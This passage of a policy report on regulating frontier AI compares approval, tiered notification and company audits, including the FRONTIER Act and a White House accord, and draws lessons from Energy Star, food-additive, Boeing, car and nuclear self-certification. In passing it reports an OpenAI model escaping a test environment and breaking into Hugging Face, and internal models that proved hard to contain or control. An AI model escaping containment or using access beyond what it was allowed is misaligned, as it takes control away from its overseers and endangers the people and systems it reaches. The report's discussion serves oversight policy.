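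The third point seems to strengthen the case for government control, even if it makes the FDA a poor template, because people who never agreed to use a model have no other protection. The second point is the most serious, because officials who approve a product assure the public that it is safe enough, and if they can't estimate the danger, they would be giving that assurance on little evidence. Sexton describes a finding of safety more modestly, as "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

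Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the difficulties with approval, so they don't reject it outright. That supports starting with notification, so that officials can learn which tests predict trouble. Supporters of approval can reply that officials can learn this way only if the mistakes are survivable. Tiered notification also depends on imperfect tests, since developers and reviewers would use the same ones to place models in tiers.

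### Minor updates

Defining the product is hardest when the product changes. If every change needed a 90-day review, Anthropic would have had to wait three months to add its improved classifier to Fable 5, even though the change made the model safer. An approval system therefore needs a rule that lets minor updates through.

The developer has to apply that rule first, because officials don't know about an update until someone tells them. American drug approval, the best-known approval system, already includes a form of tiered notification in which the company makes the initial classification. A major manufacturing change needs approval, a moderate one needs a notice, and a minor one goes into an annual report.

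The FRONTIER Act includes part of such a rule for AI. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and "any subsequent substantial modification", according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). This definition would count later training toward the total, but someone has to decide which modifications are substantial. It also barely addresses changes that need almost no training, such as giving a model new tools or more time to work on a problem.

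Suppose the government has approved Heron with a cyber score of 78, and Larkspur describes Heron 1.1 as a routine improvement. If the new version would score 90 but Larkspur hasn't tested it thoroughly, Larkspur might release it in good faith without a review. Congress could list changes that always need a review, such as further training above a set amount or any weakening of safeguards. Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI draft, could notice changes that Larkspur didn't report, but they would probably rely on its own descriptions to choose which of hundreds of updates to test.

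## The case for auditing companies instead of releases

Tiered notification and government approval both apply when a developer wants to release a particular model. Some critics object to both the timing and the focus on a single model. They would have outsiders inspect the whole company: how it tests its models, who can stop a launch, how it guards against theft, and what its staff do with a model before anyone else can use it.

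### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed regulating the few large companies that build the most powerful models. The law would identify them by a feature of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development. Lawmakers had mostly chosen between regulating models, as California's SB 1047 tried to, and regulating uses, as the EU does with hiring software.

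One reason to audit companies is that spending is a steadier guide than training compute, which doesn't reflect improvements that need little extra training. Clever engineering can't shrink a company's research budget as easily, and accountants already know how to measure it. A spending threshold also exempts a university lab or start-up that crosses a compute threshold with one efficient training run.

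The other reason to audit companies is that much of the danger depends on their conduct. Two companies could have identical models, but one might create more risk by letting its copy run unsupervised on servers with weak security. Bank examiners similarly review a bank's capital and controls rather than approve each loan.

A spending threshold would miss a company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by distilling a rival's. A capability threshold would catch that model if someone tested it. A law based on spending therefore probably needs a backstop for unusually capable models from small developers.

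### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment is the best argument for auditing companies. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house.

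If developers didn't release the models that worried them most, a rule based on release would never apply to those models. The models could still escape a test environment, as OpenAI's did before it broke into Hugging Face, and thieves could still steal them. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Starting the review clock at first internal use would bring many more filings. An auditor who visits regularly doesn't have to wait for a filing. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* takes the auditing approach and defines "deployment" to include internal use, so its safety standards apply whoever is using the model.

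### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the most detailed American bill along these lines, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed six sponsors, three from each party, and showed the bill pending in committee.

The bill bases its tiers on a developer's size, measured by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, rather than on how dangerous each model is.

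| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by release; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and regularly report the risks of internal use |
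| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

If Larkspur, the fictional developer of Heron, earned $300 million and spent $800 million on AI in each of those years, it would be in the large tier. It would need a yearly audit but not an IVO, no matter how dangerous Heron was.

The yearly auditor mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, while an IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), they are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It is odd to ask a private firm to decide this, because how much economic growth would justify a small added chance of a pandemic is a political judgement, and two honest IVOs could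 easily disagree. ARI would never let private verifiers decide whether a framework is adequate.

The IVO could at least demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would report at least every six months to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer couldn't hold back bad news. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO another seven to judge the plan. If a new ability overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to say so. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

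The other 72-hour rule requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Loss of control over a model counts even if nobody is hurt, which is not the case under California's SB 53. The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify.

The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Rep. Trahan's office says a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day.

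The federal government could not use any other power to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit seems meant to prevent improvised action like the Fable 5 directive, although an administration could still give a different reason, such as export control.

None of these tiers delays a release. A developer could publish its report and launch the model on the same day, before its IVO had examined it. The system would also start slowly, because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and the largest developers would have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO.

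The July bill revised the June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. In supporters' comments copied by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" and its narrower limits on state law. But the bill would still stop states from imposing their own new requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill lets members of the public report safety incidents confidentially, but an employee who knew that the company had hidden records from its auditor might have no incident to report.

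Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

### The White House accord

The White House has obtained a voluntary version. On 29 September, after meeting President Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

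The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out what they agreed:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

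The White House says the controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are a sensible response to the summer's break-ins, and a release rule would not have required them. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and learn nothing about its models for a year.

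Two people who work in auditing have criticised the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues for rules that protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, and strict rules would probably bring it business. Both critics still have a good point, because if no standard of work is required, a company that needs an auditor within four weeks can choose the cheapest or friendliest.

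### Would disclosure and lawsuits be enough?

Others want lighter oversight than this. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves questions open. Under the lightest approach, developers would disclose how they test their models, and courts would make them pay for any harm. Supporters argue that companies know more about their models than any inspector, and that the prospect of a large judgment gives them a reason to use that knowledge. This approach also gives no official the power to delay a product.

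Liability would have to be fairly predictable to work this way, and currently it isn't. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't avoid responsibility on the grounds that its model acted autonomously. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports a draft House bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

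Even clear liability could discourage testing, because a developer's lawyers may prefer that it ran fewer tests if the results can be used against it in court, so someone has to require the tests and the records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that even the FRONTIER Act starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Both would also help in lawsuits, so liability works better as a supplement to audits than as a replacement.

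Open-weight developers have their own reasons to resist limits on models. They can't recall a published model or stop anyone from removing its safeguards, so if a law held them responsible for what others did with modified copies, their only safe choice might be not to publish. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a broader version of this argument against SB 1047 in 2024, when he compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He wanted lawmakers to regulate applications rather than the technology.

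The motor analogy is weaker for a model that can plan and carry out much of an attack itself. But it is reasonable to worry about strangers' modifications, and company audits partly address this. An auditor can ask whether the developer tried removing the safeguards before publishing the weights, a test the developer can control. The White House framework reportedly exempts open models, while the FRONTIER Act treats a release of weights as a substantial modification if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Act's emergency orders would cover modified versions, but they would bind the developer and people acting with it, not everyone who had already downloaded a copy.

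### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The argument so far depends on auditors telling the truth about the companies that hire them. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the environmental regulator required many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who then reported to the regulator.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half into a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

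- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund;
- independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

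Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. That suggests the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. But the four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved alone.

The FRONTIER Act would repeat the most worrying feature of the old Gujarat system, because developers would choose and pay their own auditors and IVOs. It does bar a yearly auditor and its client from having a financial interest in each other, forbids payments that depend on the results, and requires the Commerce Department to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. But an auditor that expects to lose the contract over bad findings still has a reason to be lenient. Few companies would be in the top tier, so a single client could provide a large part of an IVO's income.

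The bill has some protections against this. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. This resembles the engineers' repeat visits, but the bill doesn't require officials to do it regularly or at random. The bill also shields licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Without this shield, perhaps few firms would take the work, since no auditor could pay for a disaster on that scale, but it removes another reason for IVOs to be careful.

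ARI's blueprint is closer to the Gujarat reform. Because ARI sees no healthy market in IVOs today, it would have the government do all the examining at first. Later, each developer would have two private verifiers for each kind of risk, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. Officials would still do some examinations themselves. If a developer's chosen verifier kept finding fewer problems than the assigned one, that would be a useful warning.

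None of these reforms would transfer perfectly to frontier AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while frontier AI has a handful of developers and very few people qualified to examine them. Randomly assigning auditors from a list of three firms would do little to stop them from becoming too close to the developers. The engineers in Gujarat could also check a chimney reading by taking another one, but two competent teams can test the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is.

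### What an audit can say about a new model

Audits could still make self-certification much more credible. Larkspur certified that Heron had scored only 15 in automated AI research, and it relied mostly on its own records as evidence. An auditor with access to the company could compare those records with the engineers' logs, check whether the testers had used the strongest version of the model, and ask whether anyone had left out an unfavorable result. It could also interview the staff who disagreed with the rating. A regulator could allow only companies with good audits to certify their own models, which would give Larkspur a lasting reason to keep honest records.

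An audit is much less informative about a model that didn't exist when the auditor visited. Suppose an auditor reports in January that Larkspur tests its models well, and Heron then scores 46 in biology in March. The report is a reason to trust the 46 somewhat more, but it can't show whether Heron belongs above the threshold of 50. A careful company can still build a dangerous model. And if the auditor checks only whether Larkspur followed its own framework, Larkspur can pass by following a weak one.

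The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment after a significant change in risk. For a borderline model like Heron, the assessment could work much like a consultation, with the IVO doing the technical review. But Larkspur is too small to need an IVO, and even a very large developer could release the model while the IVO was still testing it.

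## Do companies certify themselves honestly?

An audit can make a developer's certificate more believable, but under tiered notification the developer still decides what goes in it. Simple economics gives a rough idea of when a company would gain by lying, but industries that have certified their own products for years offer better evidence of what companies do.

### When under-classifying pays

Suppose a developer gains an amount G by placing a model in too low a tier and skipping the review. The regulator finds out with probability p and then imposes a penalty F. Cheating costs the developer p × F on average, so it pays whenever

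G > p × F.

Economists have analysed law-breaking this way since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose releasing a model three months earlier is worth $100 million to a developer. California's maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, could not deter it, because the developer would still gain $99 million even if the regulator caught every cheat. If the regulator catches one cheat in four, the penalty F must reach $400 million before cheating is no longer profitable.

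One in four is probably optimistic, because the regulator has to pick the right certificate to audit, find the problem and then prove it. If it audits a quarter of all certificates and can prove half of the violations among them, p is one in eight and F must reach $800 million. The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of yearly sales, which exceeds $800 million only if the company's sales are above about $27 billion.

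Besides being fined, a developer can lose the right to self-certify and have to wait for a review of every later model. If each wait costs it $100 million, losing the right for four models costs $400 million, even without a fine. This penalty is also larger for larger companies, because a developer that gains more by skipping one review also loses more by waiting for the next four.

The inequality covers a developer that knows the right tier and lies about it, but not one whose staff test half-heartedly and sincerely believe the results. It also predicts too much cheating, since plenty of companies obey rules out of conscience, habit or fear for their reputation, even when they would profit from breaking them.

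### Energy Star's invented products

Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. Until 2011, a manufacturer could usually earn it by reporting its own efficiency figures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested how well the programme detected false claims. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fake manufacturers, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and submitted 20 products that did not exist. The programme approved 15, rejected two and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended.

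One of the approved products was a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system had processed the form, and officials conceded that probably nobody had read the description, because the efficiency figures looked plausible. Another was an air cleaner, shown on the fake company's website as a space heater with a feather duster attached. Officials questioned the figures for a dehumidifier that seemed too efficient, but they accepted an email from the fake company confirming them.

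Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification, and that requirement led to both rejections. Officials rejected a fan after checking with the laboratory that had supposedly tested it and learning that the laboratory hadn't. They rejected a light bulb because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. The air cleaner also needed to meet an outside safety standard, but officials accepted the company's claim that it did without checking.

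The investigation shows how easily a liar could have got the label, but not how many real manufacturers lied. The investigators also didn't examine the checks made after sale, which included official tests of high-volume products and manufacturers' tests of each other's products. Rivals' complaints led to a 2008 agreement between LG and the Energy Department on how to test some of LG's refrigerators, and the department later ordered LG to take the label off some of them.

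Officials also hoped the criminal penalty for false statements would deter manufacturers. But only some application forms mentioned the penalty, and the wording GAO saw cited the wrong part of the US Code.

Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes the overhaul that followed the report. Since 2011, manufacturers have had to get their products tested by a recognised laboratory and certified by an independent body, which also retests a sample each year.

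An AI regulator would receive far fewer filings than Energy Star, which covered more than 40,000 product models, so somebody would presumably read them. The dehumidifier is the more worrying precedent, because if officials question a suspiciously low biology score but can't run the test themselves, they will also have to accept an emailed answer.

### Food ingredients that nobody has to report

American food law comes closer to tiered notification, because a company can decide alone or consult the regulator. A new food additive normally needs FDA approval. In 1958 Congress exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe, or GRAS, with ingredients such as oil and vinegar in mind. The FDA lets a manufacturer decide for itself that a substance is GRAS, and the manufacturer can choose whether to send the FDA a notice explaining why. Companies have had this freedom for nearly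 70 years, as PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026) notes.

Many companies don't send the FDA a notice. The agency's August 2026 economic analysis, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, counts 1,309 notices since 1998 and assumes that companies are using another 1,000 to 3,000 substances without one. On its middle estimate, companies have consulted the FDA about only 40% of these substances. The 1,000 figure comes from a 2011 study based partly on industry interviews, and the 3,000 figure is little more than a guess. The system can fairly be criticized for leaving the agency to guess.

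Neltner and colleagues (2013) examined who made the safety judgement in 451 cases that companies did show to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. Several of the researchers worked for The Pew Charitable Trusts, which summarised the results in *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013). The judgement came from an employee of the manufacturer in 22% of cases, an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer in 13%, and an expert panel chosen by the manufacturer or a consulting firm in 64%. At least one of the same ten people sat on 78% of the panels.

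Little had changed a few years later. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) examined 403 notices from 2015 to 2020 and found that seven people held 46% of all panel seats. In 2017 the FDA published non-binding draft guidance on avoiding conflicts of interest, but none of the panels from the next three years followed it.

A conflict of interest doesn't prove that a judgement was wrong. The FDA's decisions are a better check, though a rough one. By March 2025 it had finished with 1,215 notices. It had no questions about 79% of them and found the evidence insufficient in 2%. In the remaining 19%, the company asked the FDA to stop evaluating. A company can do this to avoid answering the FDA's questions, and can still sell the ingredient. Some of these companies came back later with better evidence. Still, about a fifth of the notices ended without a "no questions" response,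 even though they came from companies that had volunteered their reasoning. Companies that did not notify the FDA may well have had weaker cases.

The best-known scandal is hard to interpret. In 2022 the food-delivery company Daily Harvest used tara flour, made from the seeds of a South American tree, in a lentil dish that was linked to roughly 400 reports of illness. The company recalled the dish and, after its own investigation, identified the flour as a possible cause. In May 2024 FDA (2024) announced that tara flour did not qualify as GRAS, but that it had found no evidence that the flour caused the outbreak.

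The FDA asked Daily Harvest for records of a GRAS conclusion on its tara flour and received none, according to Marler Blog's *FDA's New GRAS Rule Cites Tara Flour* (2026), written by a lawyer whose firm represented 339 of the people who fell ill. Apparently nobody had certified the flour, though Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification Requirement* (2026) treats the case as one of a company clearing its own ingredient. When companies can keep their certificates private, officials can't tell whether a company did the work until something goes wrong.

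Reform began in March 2025, when the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending the undisclosed route. In August 2026 the FDA proposed to make notices compulsory. The public can comment until 9 December, so the old system is still in force. At an October webinar, officials stressed that qualifying ingredients would remain exempt from approval (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). A company could keep selling its ingredient during the FDA's evaluation, which could last up to 360 days. On Marler's most optimistic schedule, companies would first have to comply in 2029.

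The penalty for not filing is weak. The FDA would only treat a missing notice as a reason to examine the ingredient sooner, so F in the inequality is close to zero. Harrison and Smith (2026), in *FDA's Proposed Mandatory GRAS Rule*, argue that the companies with the weakest evidence would have the most reason not to file. They add that the FDA can't act on a missing notice until it has found the ingredient some other way. Although Harrison and Smith advise food companies and Marler sues them, all three doubt that the rule would have kept tara flour off the shelves.

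The proposal also puts honest companies at a disadvantage. A company that files might be told in a public letter that its evidence is insufficient, while a silent competitor gets no letter. Harrison and Smith would give some legal protection to companies that volunteer a full notice. An AI rule would need something similar. If Larkspur has to wait 30 days because it reported Heron's borderline biology score of 46, and could have avoided the wait by reporting 39, the rule penalizes it for being honest. The regulator could promise not to fine a developer if the developer disclosed everything and the regulator agreed to the lower tier.

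Failure to file a certificate would be a smaller problem in AI. There are only a few frontier developers, and they announce their releases, so a regulator would quickly notice a missing certificate. It might not notice if the company only used the model internally.

### Boeing's own inspectors

In US aviation, some of the people who certify a product work for its maker. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises Boeing employees to check parts of the company's designs on the agency's behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this arrangement, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

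The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading set it off repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

When a manufacturer updates a plane, the FAA decides how much new training its pilots need. Boeing was determined to get a classification that required only a short computer course. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. Southwest's first order was for 150 planes, so a stricter classification would have cost Boeing $150 million on that order alone.

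The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly in 2012, and had judged the result "catastrophic". Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but none told the agency. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure in their work for the FAA, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

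The disaster cost Boeing around $20 billion. If G was about $150 million, even a 1% chance of losing $20 billion should have been enough to deter the company. The most likely explanation is that nobody made the calculation. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a fault within seconds. People who believed that would not have thought they were risking the company's future, so a higher penalty does little to prevent this kind of sincere mistake.

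In January 2021, however, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation. Prosecutors tried only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Individuals who sign certificates may therefore fear prosecution less than lawmakers expect.

Boeing also lost some of its right to self-certify. From 2019, FAA inspectors, not Boeing's, signed the certificate that each new 737 MAX needed before delivery. This did not fix the problems in Boeing's factory, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing sign the certificates again in alternate weeks.

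Like Boeing's representatives, the employees who rate AI models work for the company whose launch they might delay. At OpenAI, for example, the leaders can reject the safety committee's recommendation. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the people who act for it inside manufacturers and made it unlawful for managers to interfere with them. An AI law could protect a developer's testers in the same way. This would help against pressure from managers, but not if the testers and managers shared a wrong assumption.

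### Cars

American carmakers have certified their own vehicles since the late 1960s. A manufacturer attaches a label stating that the car meets all federal safety standards, and sells it without seeking approval. (In Europe, an authority has to approve each type of car first.) The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then buys some new cars from dealers and tests them. If a car fails a standard or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must tell the owners and repair it for free. There are around a thousand recalls a year, and manufacturers start most of them without an order from NHTSA.

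The system depends on tests that anyone can repeat. The 1966 law behind it requires NHTSA to state its standards "in objective terms", and courts have enforced this. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court sent back a crash-protection rule because it did not specify the test dummy closely enough. Two dummies could meet the specification and give different results, so a manufacturer could not know whether its car would pass. Most of today's capability thresholds would fail that requirement badly, because test results depend so much on elicitation.

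Fines provide fairly little of the deterrence. NHTSA can fine a carmaker at most about $140 million for a related series of violations. If the chance of detection is one in four, that deters only violations that would gain the carmaker less than $35 million. Recalls and lawsuits usually threaten a carmaker with much larger losses.

The biggest failures have involved dangers that the standards did not test for. In some General Motors cars, the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM staff knew about problems with the switch for about a decade before the company began its recall in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA had also seen some of the warning signs and decided not to open an investigation. A developer could likewise release a dangerous model after truthfully certifying it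 in every category on the regulator's list.

It's hard to say whether self-certification has made American cars more or less safe than European-style approval would have, because roads, speeds and driving habits differ too much for a fair comparison. But the evidence shows that American carmakers have certified their own cars for more than half a century without routinely ignoring the standards.

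### When companies keep their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when companies police themselves in earnest. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Some plants had committed to finding and reporting their own violations in return for lower penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency.

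Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it. The plants chose whether to make the commitment, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

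If the findings carry over to AI, frequent inspection matters more than extracting promises. The commitments Anthropic made in June 2026 to get its models back would be less reliable because it made them under threat, although it also had its own reasons to keep them. Given the finding about poor records, a regulator could offer self-certification only to developers with good records, but AI developers have short records and new companies have none.

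### Which conditions carry over to AI

The cases differ mainly in whether an outsider can check the company's claim and whether anyone does.

| | Can an outsider repeat the test? | Does anyone do so? | What can happen to a company that gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Star before 2011 | Yes | Sometimes, mostly after sale | It loses the label |
| Energy Star since 2011 | Yes | Yes, before sale, and on a sample afterwards | It loses the label |
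| Food ingredients | Only with the company's evidence | The FDA reviews the evidence if the company sends a notice | The FDA can find the ingredient unlawful |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Partly, with the company's data | Boeing employees did much of the checking | Grounding, compensation and prosecution |
| Cars | Yes | NHTSA does, on a sample after sale | Recalls, lawsuits and fines |

Repeatable tests would work better for some AI risks than for others. A regulator could specify a set of hacking tasks quite exactly, including the tools and the time allowed. A test of how much a model would help a novice make a pathogen is much harder to specify, which is one more reason to limit self-certification to models far below every threshold.

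Buying the product anonymously, as NHTSA does, would work less well. A regulator could pay for access to Heron, but it would get the public version, which refuses dangerous requests. To find out what Heron could do without the refusals, the regulator would need a version that only Larkspur has, and the law would have to give inspectors access to it, preferably without much warning. Open-weight models are easier to check, since anyone can download one and train the refusals out of it. The Gujarat experiment, in which engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, suggests that checking even a random sample can make reports more honest.

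Recalls, as used for cars, would also work well for models that run on the developer's own servers. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours, faster than any carmaker could repair a fleet. A developer that expects its model to be withdrawn if it cheats has a strong reason to certify honestly. Open weights can't be recalled once released, so this deterrent is missing, and a regulator should be much more reluctant to accept a developer's own certificate for them.

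Early warning is the hardest condition to reproduce. Defective cars produce complaints, repair bills and small accidents, and a regulator that tracks them can often act before many people die. Small cyber incidents might give a similar warning about a model whose risk its developer had underestimated. But a model that could help someone start a pandemic might give no warning, because nearly all its users would be asking it about something else.

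## Existing systems that let companies decide or ask

Even an honest company may not know whether its product crosses a threshold. American nuclear operators, exporters and plant breeders have worked under rules that let them decide for themselves in some cases and go to a regulator in others. The tests in these rules are mostly more exact than the capability categories in AI developers' frameworks. Even so, two reactors closed after a decision made under one of the rules, and a court threw out another of the rules.

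### Changes at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a power plant on the basis of a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents that could happen there and the methods for calculating their effects. Operators keep changing their plants afterwards, and the NRC doesn't try to approve every change. Under a regulation known as 10 CFR 50.59, an operator can go ahead alone if the change doesn't alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence, and meets none of eight criteria. The current wording is in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. An operator must first get a licence amendment if the change would:

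- make an accident covered in the report more than minimally more frequent;
- make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
- make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
- make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
- make possible a type of accident that the report doesn't cover;
- make possible a malfunction with a result that the report doesn't cover;
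- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material;
- depart from the report's methods for showing that the plant is safe.

The operator first screens the change to see whether it affects anything the safety report relies on. If it does, the operator writes an evaluation against the eight criteria. The operator must keep its records of a physical change until the licence ends, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. NRC inspectors check a sample of these evaluations, but the agency may not learn of other changes until long after the operator makes them.

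Getting an amendment is much harder. The NRC publishes the request, gives the public a chance to ask for a hearing, and gives written reasons for its decision. The rule has no middle step where an unsure operator can ask the NRC to confirm that a change needs no amendment.

Operators and NRC staff have disagreed about which changes need NRC approval. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, set out the staff's position where it differed from industry practice. Two years later the staff revised the rule to clarify its criteria, as Travers (1999) explained in *Plans for Final Rule*. The old rule required approval for any change that might make an accident more likely, while the new one allowed minimal increases. Industry guidance endorsed by the NRC partly defines "minimal" in numbers. For example, an increase in the calculated radiation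 dose from an accident generally counts as minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the remaining margin below the limit.

### San Onofre

Southern California Edison installed new steam generators in both working reactors at California's San Onofre nuclear plant, in Unit 2 in January 2010 and in Unit 3 a year later. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them, so the tube walls help to keep radioactive material in. The new generators came from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and were not identical to the old ones.

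Edison applied the eight criteria and concluded that it needed NRC approval for only a few related changes to the technical specifications. These covered tube inspection and repair, and the peak pressure inside the containment building after an accident. It treated the rest of the replacement, including the new design, as a change it could make without approval. NRC inspectors reviewed the Unit 2 evaluation in 2009 and found no problems.

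On 31 January 2012, Unit 3 began leaking radioactive water from the reactor side of a steam generator into the clean side, and Edison shut it down. Edison estimated that the leak gave a member of the public a dose of 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the yearly limit. But more than 100 tubes in the nearly new generators had worn significantly by rubbing against each other, and NRC inspectors reported that eight failed pressure tests. Unit 2, already shut for routine work, had two tubes with similar wear.

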